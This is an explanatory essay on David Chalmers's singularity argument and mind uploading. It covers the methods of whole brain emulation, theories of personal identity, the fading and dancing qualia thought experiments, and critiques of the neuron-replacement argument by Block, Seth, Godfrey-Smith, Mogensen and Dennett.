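# Mind uploading, survival and consciousness in the philosophical debate on the singularity

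## What is mind uploading, and why does it come up in debates about superintelligence?

Mind uploading is the transfer of a person's mental processes from a brain to a computer, and the resulting computer-based system is called an upload. Nobody has uploaded a human being or yet knows how to. Researchers on the engineering side usually use the term "whole brain emulation". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the basic idea as scanning one particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave, on suitable hardware, essentially as that brain would.

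"Emulation" has a narrower meaning here than "simulation". A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can imitate the person's style and opinions, but if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. A true emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

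For a long time uploading was a subject for science fiction, Internet forums and popular books. The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, wanted academic philosophers and scientists to take it up, and he devoted much of a long article in *The Singularity* to it (Chalmers 2010).

### The argument for superintelligence

The article discusses uploading only near the end. It starts with an idea about machines that the statistician I.J. Good published in 1965. A machine more intelligent than any human would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a successor more intelligent than itself, and the successor could do the same. This runaway growth in intelligence is called the "singularity", or intelligence explosion.

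Chalmers uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and "AI+" for artificial intelligence beyond that of the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
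4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of will, or active prevention.

Brain emulation is part of Chalmers's case for the first premise. If the brain is a machine and engineers can emulate it, they can produce AI that way. He therefore sees the technology both as a possible route to human-level AI and as a way for existing people to keep up with whatever comes afterwards.

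### Four places for humans

What would become of humans in a world that contained AI+ or AI++? Chalmers sees four options: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Under isolation, humans have little or no contact with the more intelligent systems, perhaps because one group or the other lives in a virtual world. Chalmers compares this to a culture that ignores progress elsewhere, and expects many people to find it unattractive. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the machines as their inferiors. He doubts this could work, since the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and he thinks human lives would lose much of their significance. The prospect would be better if the machines cared above all about human happiness, but he would still much rather be their peer.

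That leaves integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves. They might enhance their brains directly, or emulate them first and enhance the emulation. Chalmers is judging in terms of self-interest here, and whether integration is a sound plan for humanity is a separate question.

Chalmers thinks that, in the long run, people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely, rather than keep the brain and add to it. He gives the point only one sentence, but the likely reasoning is that a brain with electronic additions would still have to wait for its neurons at every step that runs through them. Neurons do not get faster with each generation of hardware, so an enhanced human who kept them would fall further and further behind.

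### How uploading might work

The forms of uploading differ in what happens to the original brain and in how quickly the change takes place.

Chalmers reports a widely held view that **destructive uploading** is the form most likely to become feasible first. In the version he describes, serial sectioning, technicians freeze a brain and analyze it layer by layer. They record where the neurons and other relevant parts are and how they connect, then load this information into a computer model that accurately simulates how neurons behave. If the whole brain is replaced at once, this is called instant destructive uploading. There can also be a delay, possibly long, between scan and activation, as when someone arranges to have their brain frozen after death in the hope of being uploaded later.

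Neuroscientists already do something like the first half of this in small animals. They fix a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections often just tens of nanometers thick, and image the sections with an electron microscope. Software traces the outlines of the neurons, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that this work has produced several complete wiring diagrams of the adult fruit fly brain, and that proofreading is under way for larval zebrafish. The second half is much less advanced. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but researchers cannot yet infer from it how those neurons behave. They also need recordings from the living animal, and no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Most of the unsolved work in Chalmers' recipe is therefore in the "accurate simulation".

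**Gradual uploading** replaces the parts of a working brain one by one with artificial parts that have the same function, until none of the original remains. The most discussed method is nanotransfer. A tiny device, perhaps a robot, enters the brain and attaches to a single neuron. It learns to reproduce the neuron's behavior and records its connections. Once the match is good enough, the device takes the neuron's place, perhaps using a radio link to a computer outside the skull that does the processing. Then it moves on to the next neuron.

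Sandberg and Bostrom grant that gradual replacement might calm fears about losing one's consciousness or identity during the process. But they think it would be very hard to engineer, because the devices would have to scan a living, changing brain while connecting to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimeter. Anyone who could build such devices could also scan a brain by taking it apart, which is simpler. So they do not expect gradual replacement to come first, though they allow that people may eventually prefer it.

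**Nondestructive uploading** creates an upload while leaving the original brain alive. Nanotransfer might also do this if the devices copied neurons without replacing them. The ideal method would be a scan from outside the head, similar to functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) but detailed enough to show single synapses, the junctions between neurons. In 2010, Chalmers did not expect such technology soon, and noninvasive methods still cannot resolve individual neurons.

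There may also be a physical barrier to scanning a living brain. Of the noninvasive methods that Sandberg and Bostrom consider, only magnetic resonance imaging looks usable even in principle. But a living brain moves with every heartbeat, each doubling of resolution cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of eight, and the diffusion of water in the tissue blurs anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometers, which includes synapses. They conclude that scanning a living brain this way is probably ruled out, and that the alternatives would need either very invasive probes or advanced nanomedicine.

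**Reconstructive uploading** uses records of a person instead of the brain itself: old brain scans and medical data, genetic material, audio and video, the person's writings, and other people's memories of them. Chalmers thinks a superintelligence might be able to reconstruct much of a person from these records, because human brains share a lot of structure, which narrows the possibilities.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a reason to doubt that a person could be reconstructed from records of their outward life alone. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths, and a lifetime of recorded experience comes to less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. That is at most two bits per synapse, with none left to specify which neurons connect to which. The diary-trained model fails for the same reason. Detailed brain images would avoid this objection, but reconstructing a person from them is close to ordinary uploading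 with a long delay between the scan and the reconstruction.

### "Will I survive?"

Anyone considering uploading would want to know whether they would survive it. Chalmers divides this into two questions: whether the upload would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person.

Being conscious here means having experiences that feel like something from the inside, such as seeing red or being in pain. If an upload had no such experiences, the person would either be gone or be left with what Chalmers calls "a sort of zombified existence", however well the upload talked and worked.

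Chalmers distinguishes two views about which kinds of system can be conscious. *Biological* theorists hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so a silicon system that copied your brain's every operation would feel nothing when it said its tooth hurt. *Functionalists* hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of, so the same system would feel the toothache. Chalmers lists John Searle and Ned Block as sympathetic to the biological view, and Daniel Dennett and himself as sympathetic to the functionalist one. His main argument for functionalism is a thought experiment in which silicon parts replace neurons one at a time.

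Both labels, as Chalmers uses them, cover only the physical conditions under which consciousness occurs and leave open what consciousness is. He can therefore be a functionalist in this sense and also a dualist, who believes that consciousness is something beyond the physical processes it accompanies.

Even if an upload is conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. This question requires distinguishing two meanings of "identical". Things are *qualitatively* identical when they are exactly alike, as two new coins from the same mint might be. They are *numerically* identical when they are one and the same thing, as the coin in your pocket now is the coin you put there this morning. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has the same qualities and the same kind of experiences as he does. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. Similarly,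 a perfect upload would be very like the original person, but it is an open question whether it would be numerically identical to them. Optimists about uploading think that a person can survive it, and pessimists think that a person cannot.

Which side one takes depends largely on what one thinks keeps a person in existence from one year to the next:

- *Biological* theories make survival depend on the brain or the living organism. A patient who loses every memory but whose brain and body live on is still the same person, and an upload, which has neither, is not.
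- *Psychological* theories make it depend on the right kind of mental continuity, such as memories and intentions that earlier mental states have caused. An upload that remembers your wedding because you were there, and means to finish the book you began, has a good claim to be you.
- *Closest-continuer* theories make a person survive as whichever later being is most closely related to them, within certain limits. If the scan destroys your brain, you are the upload; if the brain lives on, you are the one who still has it.

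Biological theories of consciousness and biological theories of identity have little in common besides the name. For example, someone could consistently believe that silicon systems can be conscious but that none could ever be *them*.

Philosophers were arguing about these theories long before uploading came up, and they still disagree. Chalmers takes much of his framework from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which uses teletransportation, the making of an exact duplicate out of new matter, much as Chalmers uses uploading. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 percent accepted or leaned toward a psychological view and 17 percent a biological one. Chalmers leans toward the psychological view, without much confidence.

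### The symposium

The article grew out of talks that Chalmers gave in 2009 and 2010. In *Introduction*, Awret (2012) recalls that he and Chalmers agreed after a consciousness conference in Tucson that the topic would suit a special edition of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. The journal published the article in 2010 with a call for responses. The responses filled two issues in 2012, which Awret guest-edited, and Chalmers replied to them the same year. He also published the part on uploading separately in *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014).

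In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counts 26 contributions from a group that included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, an economist, a physicist, a psychiatrist and two writers. Nearly half of the contributions deal mainly with whether there will be a singularity, or human-level AI, at all. Fewer discuss uploading and the questions around it.

Two of them doubted that it could be done. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield pointed out that neurons are not fixed components, since they keep adapting to new situations. Chalmers replied that a simulation can include this adaptation, which makes the task bigger but not different in kind. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky suggested that an exact copy of a human being might require a rerun of the history of the universe. Chalmers answered that the copy need not be exact, and that it is enough for the simulated parts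 to match the real ones to within something like the brain's ordinary background noise. This seems right in principle, but Zanichelli and colleagues still count the level of detail required among the field's central unknowns. Nobody can yet say, for example, whether a faithful emulation must include particular proteins or the brain's non-neuronal cells.

On identity, the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubted that anyone could survive uploading, even the gradual kind. The philosopher Barry Dainton tied survival to continuity of consciousness, in which each moment of experience flows into the next within a single stream. The psychologist Susan Blackmore took up the idea that nobody survives even from one day to the next, at least in the way people naturally suppose, and found it liberating.

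Three others wrote mainly about consciousness. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil largely agreed with Chalmers that machines that appear conscious will almost certainly be conscious. The philosopher Richard Brown argued against the principle that the same organization always produces the same experience. Dennett accepted the neuron-replacement argument but thought it counted against Chalmers' own belief that a complete physical description leaves out consciousness.

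## Why does Chalmers think an upload would be conscious?

No instrument detects consciousness, and scientists have no agreed theory of why brains produce it. Chalmers concedes that nobody has any idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but nobody has any idea how a mass of neurons could be either, and yet brains are conscious. No one has found a difference in principle that would let neurons but not silicon produce consciousness, so he thinks the default assumption should be that both can.

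Many people have the opposite intuition. Ned Block imagined the people of China interacting in the same pattern as the parts of a brain, and he found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. A functionalist can answer that it seems no less strange for 10¹¹ neurons to produce a mind. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) describes this as a stand-off between intuitions, with little to settle it, and offers two thought experiments to break it.

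### What an isomorph shares with a brain

Both thought experiments compare a brain with a functional isomorph, a system that has the brain's functional organization in a different material. A functional organization consists of a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules for how they change. The rules fix how each component's next state depends on the current states of all the components and on input from outside. They also fix the system's output. If sᵢ(t) is the state of component i at time t, and x(t) is the input, each rule for a component has the form

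sᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t))

The states could be the firing of neurons or numbers in a chip, and the rules would be the same.

How many components a system has depends on how finely one divides it. Chalmers requires a description fine enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. Describing the brain as just two hemispheres is too coarse, because many very different systems would fit that description. He expects that one component per neuron would probably be enough, though other brain cells would count as components too if they also matter. The two systems must also be in matching states at the time, since even identical twins have different experiences when one is asleep and the other is awake.

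Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that a silicon isomorph of a human brain is possible. If neurons did something that no computer could calculate, a computer program could not be such an isomorph. But that would only show that this kind of upload cannot exist, and Chalmers is asking whether it would be conscious if it existed.

### Replacing one neuron at a time

Chalmers tries to show that if your silicon isomorph, which he calls Robot, felt nothing at all, something very hard to believe would follow. He imagines a series of systems from you to Robot, each only slightly different from the one before.

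In the first operation, a surgeon replaces a single neuron with a chip. Converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other converters turn the result back into signals that the neighboring neurons can use. In the next operation, the surgeon replaces an adjacent neuron and removes the converters between the two chips, which can now exchange digital signals directly. The silicon region grows in this way, with converters only along its edge, until no neurons remain.

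Each chip does exactly what the neuron it replaced did, so the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before. The patient behaves and talks exactly as they would have without the surgery. If they said they were conscious before, they still say so. Their consciousness must vanish suddenly at some point, fade away over many operations, or remain.

To rule out sudden loss, Chalmers imagines the surgeon taking the critical step more slowly. Suppose consciousness disappears when the surgeon replaces a particular block of a billion neurons. The surgeon could instead replace that block in ten or more smaller pieces. Consciousness would then either fade as the pieces go in, which is no longer sudden loss, or disappear at one of them, and the surgeon could divide that piece in turn. With ten pieces each time, nine rounds reduce a billion neurons to one. So anyone who believes in sudden loss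 must eventually say that a person's whole conscious life can depend on a single neuron, or even on a few molecules inside it.

By switching between that neuron and its chip, someone could turn a whole field of experience on and off. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre, because it would require a brute jump in the laws of nature, and no known fundamental law has one. In chaotic systems a small cause can have a large effect, but the effect still varies continuously with the cause. If consciousness were lost this way, there would be intermediate cases, and it would fade rather than vanish suddenly. Chalmers admits that he cannot disprove sudden loss, because his case against it rests on what other laws are like, and the laws of consciousness might be different. But there is no other reason to expect such a jump.

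### Joe at the basketball game

To test the idea that consciousness fades, Chalmers imagines the series of systems at a basketball game, among shouting fans and players in bright red and yellow uniforms. The original person also has a throbbing headache. If Robot feels nothing and there is no sudden loss, the series has to go roughly like this:

| How much of the brain is silicon | What the person says | What the person feels |
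| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The uniforms are bright red and yellow, the crowd is loud, and my head is throbbing | Bright red and yellow, a loud crowd, a throbbing headache |
| One neuron | The same | Almost exactly the same |
| About half (a system called "Joe") | The same | Pale pink with fewer distinct shades, a distant rumble, the mildest twinge |
| Nearly all | The same | Little or nothing |
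| All (Robot) | The same | Nothing |

The trouble with Joe is that he is wrong about almost everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out. He exclaims about the vivid uniforms while experiencing a tepid pink. If you show him two close shades of red, he tells them apart as well as ever, because his visual system still responds differently to them, and he thinks he sees the difference. But the two may look the same in his experience.

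Chalmers mentions other ways consciousness could fade. A patient might lose visual experience but keep hearing, or their experience of color might be reduced to black and white. The patient would be just as mistaken in these cases.

Experience also fades in everyday cases, such as falling asleep, but a drowsy person functions less well and does not believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. Some blind patients insist that they can see. Chalmers sets these cases aside because something has gone wrong with how the patients form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. He specifically finds it implausible that a conscious, rational being whose mind is working properly could be massively mistaken about its own experience. Robot would not be a counterexample, since if Robot feels nothing, then in a sense nobody is there to be mistaken. The argument therefore depends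 on the cases in the middle, so it is not a slippery-slope argument, which would claim that the two ends must be alike because each step between them is small.

If consciousness neither vanishes suddenly nor fades, Joe experiences the game as vividly as the original person did, and so does Robot, contrary to the initial assumption.

Chalmers adds that in practice people would find the alternatives hard to take seriously. He expects that if many of our friends and relatives had part of their brains replaced and behaved normally, few of us would think they had lost consciousness. He thinks the idea would come to seem like the hypothesis that people of another ethnicity or gender are zombies. This prediction is probably right, but the patients would behave normally whether or not they had lost consciousness, so their families' conviction would not be much evidence either way.

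### Earlier versions

The replacement story predates 1995. Chalmers cites versions by Zenon Pylyshyn in 1980, Steven Savitt in the early 1980s, Tom Cuda in 1985 and John Searle in 1992. Pylyshyn and Savitt were responding to Searle, who had argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

In Searle's own version, you find to your amazement that you are going blind as the chips go in. A doctor holds up a red object and asks what you see. You want to cry out that you can't see anything, but you hear your own voice, which you can't control, say that you see a red object. In the end your experience shrinks to nothing, and nobody else ever knows. Unlike Joe, who is mistaken, Searle's patient knows exactly what is happening but cannot say so.

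Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could account for the patient's horrified thoughts. The remaining neurons are in the same states they would have been in if the patient had been happily watching the game, and Searle would not want to say that the silicon is having the thoughts. So the patient's thoughts would have changed from "nice game" to "I'm going blind" without any change in how anything in the brain works. Someone could accept that only if they believed that thought is independent of the brain's functioning, as a strong kind of dualist might.

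Searle also mentions that the chips might paralyze or otherwise impair the patient. In that case the chips have not preserved the brain's functional organization, so the result is not an isomorph.

### The switch

The argument about Joe leaves open the possibility that an upload would be conscious but have different experiences, so that it would see blue where you see red. Philosophers call this *inverted qualia*. The intermediate cases don't rule this out, because someone halfway between you and such an upload need not be badly wrong about anything. They might see some shade between red and blue, but they would still have vivid experiences and see as many distinctions as they claimed to.

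So Chalmers constructs a second thought experiment, which he calls *dancing qualia*. Suppose that you see red when you look at an apple and your silicon isomorph sees blue. Between you and the isomorph is a series of systems, each with another 10 percent of the system replaced by silicon. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so at least one pair of neighbors in the series must have noticeably different experiences. Call them Ann and Bill. They are the same except that a region making up at most a tenth of the system is neural in Ann and silicon in Bill. For simplicity, say that Ann sees red and Bill sees blue.

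A surgeon now puts a copy of Bill's silicon circuit into Ann's head as a backup, along with a switch. Both circuits receive the same signals, so they stay synchronized, but only one at a time affects the rest of the brain. While the neural circuit is in control, Ann sees red. When she flips the switch, the silicon circuit takes over. She is now just like Bill, apart from a neural circuit that no longer affects the rest of her brain, so she should see blue. If she flips the switch back and forth, the apple should alternate between looking red and looking blue to her.

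But Ann does not notice any change, because the rest of her brain receives the same signals as if she had left the switch alone. Even if she were staring at the apple and thinking about its color, she would be certain that it had looked red the whole time. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistake, and concludes that the two circuits must produce the same experience.

The switch gives a reason to think that an upload would have the same kinds of experience as the original. It also strengthens the case that an upload would be conscious at all. If a silicon system has no experience, the series must include neighbors whose experiences differ noticeably in vividness, and switching between their circuits would make Ann's experience go from vivid to dull and back without her noticing. Joe's error builds up over many operations, whereas Ann's would happen in an instant, while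 she was paying full attention.

Anyone who accepts that this could happen faces a further problem. The molecules in your neurons are constantly changing without affecting how the neurons function. If experience depends on the material and not just on the functioning, your own qualia might be changing right now. Most people would dismiss this because they think they would notice, but someone who accepts that Ann would not notice can no longer give that reason.

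Chalmers points out that surgeons could in principle carry out the experiment, and he is sure the subject would report seeing a constant red. He thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. That claim seems too strong, because the design of the experiment guarantees the same report even if the subject's experience changes. The argument depends on how much we trust people to notice changes in their experience, and the experiment would not test that.

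The switch has to control a fairly small part of the brain. If it replaced half, one could say that flipping it created a new person with no earlier experience to compare with the present one. Chalmers thinks 20 or 25 percent might still be small enough. The argument also cannot rule out very slight inversions, such as between two similar dark reds with a series of indistinguishable shades between them, or inversions at the edge of vision where the person is not paying attention. He considers these possible but arbitrary, because it is unclear why small inversions could happen but large ones could not.

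Another gap, which matters more for uploading, concerns speed. Nobody can swap circuits between a brain and an isomorph that runs a thousand times faster, because the parts would not work together. Chalmers suggests running the experiment on a slowed-down version of the isomorph, which leaves the possibility that a change of speed could by itself invert qualia. He thinks it would be odd if speed had this effect when nothing else did. But one of his main reasons for uploading is to keep up with much faster machines, and anyone planning to run at high speed would be relying on this judgment as well as on the swapping experiment.

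### Organizational invariance

Chalmers concludes from the two arguments that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same fine-grained functional organization has exactly the same kinds of experience, whatever it is made of. He calls this the principle of *organizational invariance*.

This also gives Chalmers an answer to a common complaint about computer simulations, that a simulated rainstorm does not get anything wet. He agrees about the rainstorm, because wetness requires water and a simulation copies only the storm's pattern. But some properties depend only on the pattern. A simulated computer, for example, really is a computer, since it can run programs and produce results. If consciousness also depends only on pattern, then a good enough simulation of a conscious brain would be conscious. The comparison shows that simulation can be enough for some properties, but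 Chalmers needs the replacement arguments to show that consciousness is one of them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, holds that consciousness is more like wetness, and that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition without implementing it.

The principle also applies to systems much stranger than silicon chips. Chalmers repeats the replacement story with tiny people who each do the work of one neuron, and concludes that Block's population of China would be conscious if it were organized in the right way. He then lets the tiny people take over one another's jobs and keep written records, until a single one is doing all the work by updating marks on paper. He thinks even this system would have experiences, although the person updating the marks would not share them. Some readers will see this as a reason to reject the argument,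 but Chalmers accepts the conclusion. He doesn't trust intuitions about which systems can be conscious, since they would also count against brains.

### What the arguments assume

The two arguments need quite a few assumptions:

1. The original person is conscious.
2. A silicon isomorph of the brain is possible, so chips can do everything that the relevant parts of the brain do.
3. A series of small replacements connects the brain to the isomorph and preserves the functional organization throughout. It does not matter if surgeons could never do this in practice.
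4. The laws that connect experience with physical systems have no sudden jumps.
5. A person's beliefs cannot change while everything in their brain goes on functioning in the same way.
6. A rational person whose mind is working normally is not massively wrong about their own experience.
7. A rational person who is paying attention notices a large change in their experience. The switch argument needs this, and it also needs Ann to be the same person before and after.
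8. Differences in speed or in past history do not change experience by themselves.

The argument depends mostly on its assumptions about how well people know their own experience. Chalmers supports them by pointing out that in every familiar case, people who are not distracted or irrational can judge their experiences fairly accurately. But all of these cases involve ordinary biological brains, and critics have asked whether the same must be true of a half-silicon brain.

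Even if all the assumptions hold, the conclusion is only that our laws of nature rule out an unconscious isomorph. Chalmers thinks such an isomorph is still logically possible, in the same way that a stone falling upward violates the actual laws but involves no contradiction. He does not claim more because he sees no contradiction in Joe or Ann, though both are very implausible, and because the arguments start from the fact that human brains are conscious, which we know from experience and not from logic. He calls the resulting view *nonreductive functionalism*. On this view, the right organization guarantees consciousness by natural law, but consciousness may still be something over and above the organization.

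In *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen points out that the principle of organizational invariance could be true even if no conscious system without neurons is possible. The laws of nature might allow only neurons, glia and similar materials to have the required organization. Someone who wants to upload therefore also needs the second assumption on the list.

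### Dennett's question

Dennett likes both arguments and cannot see why they did not change Chalmers's mind about consciousness. If the right functional organization always brings the same experience, he wonders why Chalmers still thinks that consciousness is a further fact, over and above the physical ones. In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) calls the singularity article "a mystery story of sorts" and, as Awret reports, speculates about why Chalmers holds the further-fact view.

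The view starts from an *epistemic gap* between physical knowledge and knowledge of experience. The best-known illustration is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who knows everything about the physical processes involved in color vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She seems not to know what it is like to see red. Chalmers thinks you could also know every physical fact about a mouse without knowing what it is like to be a mouse, or whether it is like anything at all. *Type-A materialists*, such as Dennett, deny that there is a gap, while *type-B materialists* accept it but still think consciousness is physical.

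Chalmers replies that the replacement arguments only show that if a brain is conscious, its silicon isomorph is conscious too. They don't explain why the brain is conscious. In his words, "type-A materialism in, type-A materialism out; epistemic gap in, epistemic gap out." Knowing all about the chips would tell you as much about the isomorph's experience as knowing all about the neurons would tell you about the brain's, whether that is everything or leaves something out.

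This reply seems right. If you learn that two sealed boxes have the same contents, you still don't know what is in either of them. But Chalmers still has to explain something that Dennett doesn't. The arguments work only if people's judgments about their experience continue to match the experience itself. A type-A materialist would expect this, because on that view having an experience is just the brain functioning in a certain way, which includes making those judgments. If consciousness is a further fact, some law of nature has to keep the judgments and the experience matched. There may well be such a law, but Chalmers can be no more confident that Joe is impossible than he is that the law holds.

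The disagreement about the gap goes back to the 1990s. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett attacked Chalmers's distinction between the "easy" problems of explaining what the brain does and the "hard" problem of explaining why there is any experience. He compared Chalmers to a vitalist telling molecular biologists that reproduction, development and growth are only the easy problems of life. Chalmers thinks Dennett's arguments work only for people who already accept their conclusion. The vitalist comparison does seem to have this weakness. Growth and reproduction are things organisms do, so an account of the mechanisms can explain them fully, and the dispute is over whether the same is true of experience.

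According to Chalmers, Ray Kurzweil also combines functionalism about which systems are conscious with a belief in the gap, and holds that ascribing consciousness to anyone else takes a "leap of faith". But Kurzweil's confidence in machines that appear conscious goes further than the replacement arguments, which cover only systems that reproduce the fine-grained organization of a conscious brain. The language model trained on a diary does not reproduce that organization, however much it sounds like the diary's author, so the arguments leave open whether it would feel anything.

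## Does the neuron-replacement argument work?

Greenfield thought the neuron-replacement story was logical as a concept but, as Awret summarizes her, "meaningless and unhelpful" in reality. Many later critics start from the same doubt. If no chip can do everything a neuron does, Joe and Ann could never exist, so the strangeness of their errors does not matter. Other critics accept that such chips are possible but question whether those errors are so hard to believe.

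### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

Greenfield observed that copying a neuron's ability to adapt would require simulating all the chemistry behind it. Chalmers accepts this, and guesses that researchers will be able to simulate single cells well, including their connections and plasticity, by the end of this century. They might need a second century for the remaining structure inside neurons, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admits that these are "seat-of-the-pants" estimates.

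Plotnitsky doubted that anyone can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like. Chalmers answered that a simulation only has to match the brain to within the brain's background noise, an argument that goes back to his book *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Random fluctuations make a neuron respond slightly differently each time it receives the same input. It can only reliably respond within a certain range, and a chip that stays within that range does just as well.

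The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks this comparison leaves out too much. In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he points out that neurons change as a result of their own activity, so a small difference in one response affects how the cell responds later. These differences compound over time, but two runs of the same living brain would diverge for the same reason, and nobody would conclude that one of them had lost consciousness. What matters is whether the chip can change with use the way a neuron does.

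Godfrey-Smith also makes the more basic objection that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate doesn't make sense. A process in the chip might take a millisecond longer than it did in the neuron, or two processes might be slightly less synchronized. He thinks there is no answer to whether the function is still the same, because functional similarity comes in degrees. As the surgeon replaces more neurons, the patient's behavior will also change, at first by milliseconds and millimeters. He concludes that we have no reason to think experience stays the same.

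He is probably right that no replacement would leave everything exactly as it was, but Joe's case doesn't seem to require an exact match. If Joe reacts a millisecond late and still insists that the tepid pink uniforms are bright red, his mistake is as strange as before. The objection becomes serious if the differences grow until the patient no longer thinks and acts like a normal person, because the patient is then not even roughly an isomorph and the argument does not apply.

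Whether the differences would grow that large depends on how neurons work. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is the best-known current defender of *biological naturalism*, the view that consciousness depends on properties of living systems. He opposes *computational functionalism*, the view that the right computations are enough. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, collects reasons for doubting that silicon could take over a neuron's job:

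- Nitric oxide carries signals in the brain by diffusing freely through cell membranes. A silicon replacement would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places.
- Some neurons appear to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their own metabolism. Their firing is therefore tied to a chemical process that a chip does not have.
- The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that evolution has built up many dependencies between what the brain does and the materials that do it. Changing the material would disturb many functions at once.

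In a later essay, *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth concludes that the replacement argument "fails at its first hurdle". He thinks only another biological neuron could replace a neuron seamlessly, and ideally the same one.

These examples are not equally strong. A chip has no metabolic waste to clear, but its designers could include a model of the waste and make the chip fire whenever the neuron would have fired, so the neighboring neurons would receive the same spikes. Nitric oxide is harder to deal with, because a chip inside living tissue would have to exchange a real gas with the cells around it. A complete simulation would avoid that problem by simulating the gas too, but the argument about Joe needs a working mixture of neurons and chips.

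The *neuron doctrine* is the assumption that the spikes neurons send one another are the only brain activity that matters for cognition and consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a classification of objections to digital consciousness, points out that someone can reject this doctrine for two reasons. They may think the brain's chemistry or physical causal structure is necessary for consciousness, or they may only think that a conscious program would have to include more than spikes, which leaves digital consciousness possible.

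Defenders of the argument often reply that we can imagine that the chips work. Seth answers that imagining something the laws of nature rule out tells us little about the actual world. This is fair if the laws do rule out such chips, but his examples show only that the replacement would be extremely difficult. Seth himself says that they do not show a conscious silicon system to be impossible.

### Would some other kind of consciousness do?

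Some philosophers think the replacement argument fails but that consciousness could still occur in other materials. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a 2026 draft, Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with Cao and Godfrey-Smith that we probably cannot make silicon substitutes that preserve everything relevant to behavior. Their own argument for consciousness in other materials is about aliens.

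They conservatively estimate that the observable universe contains at least a thousand species, over its whole history, that are capable of complex communication, cooperation and pursuit of goals. That requires only one such species for every billion galaxies. Many of these species would have a different chemistry from ours, because other environments favor other molecules. It would be a remarkable coincidence if only the species with our chemistry were conscious. So some of the others are probably conscious too, which would mean that consciousness can occur in substantially different materials.

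Even if this argument works, it doesn't help much with uploading. Pober and Schwitzgebel grant that *humanlike* consciousness may require functions that only cells very much like our neurons can perform. An upload might then have some alien kind of experience, or none, but a person considering the procedure wants to go on having experiences like their own. They also disagree about computer chips. Pober thinks we should assume that present chips cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think otherwise. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to rule out chips if a system made of them can behave in a sophisticated enough way.

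### Could Joe be wrong about his own experience?

Now suppose the chips work perfectly. Ned Block's main objection is that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on what the brain is made of, the patient's experience will change as the chips go in. But the patient will talk normally either way, so normal behavior can't show that the experience stayed the same. The philosopher John Danaher, who set out the argument premise by premise for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, also suspects that the case against fading assumes the functionalism that Chalmers wants to establish.

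I think this objection is right about a common version of the argument, in which the patient's reports serve as evidence that nothing has changed. But Chalmers's own version rests on his claim about how well rational people know their own experience, so a critic must give a reason to doubt that claim.

Block's reason is that Joe's mind may not be working properly. Joe's processes for judging his own experience give badly wrong results, and it seems natural to call that a malfunction. Chalmers answers that these processes work as well as the original person's, since the two are functional isomorphs. But this treats "working properly" as a matter of functional organization alone, which a biological theorist has no reason to accept. Mogensen thinks Block has found a real gap in the argument, although he would not be surprised if someone repaired it, because something bizarre is clearly going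 on in Joe's case.

The blind patients whom Chalmers set aside, who insist that they can see, have Anton syndrome, which results from damage to the visual parts of the brain. Mogensen argues that Chalmers needs to explain why Joe's case is so much harder to accept than theirs, which everyone has to accept. Chalmers can reply that the damage affects what the patients can do as well as what they believe. Someone with Anton syndrome cannot reliably tell you what is in front of them, whereas Joe can distinguish two shades of red. So the syndrome shows that people can be wrong about their own experience, but not that they can be wrong while everything else works normally.

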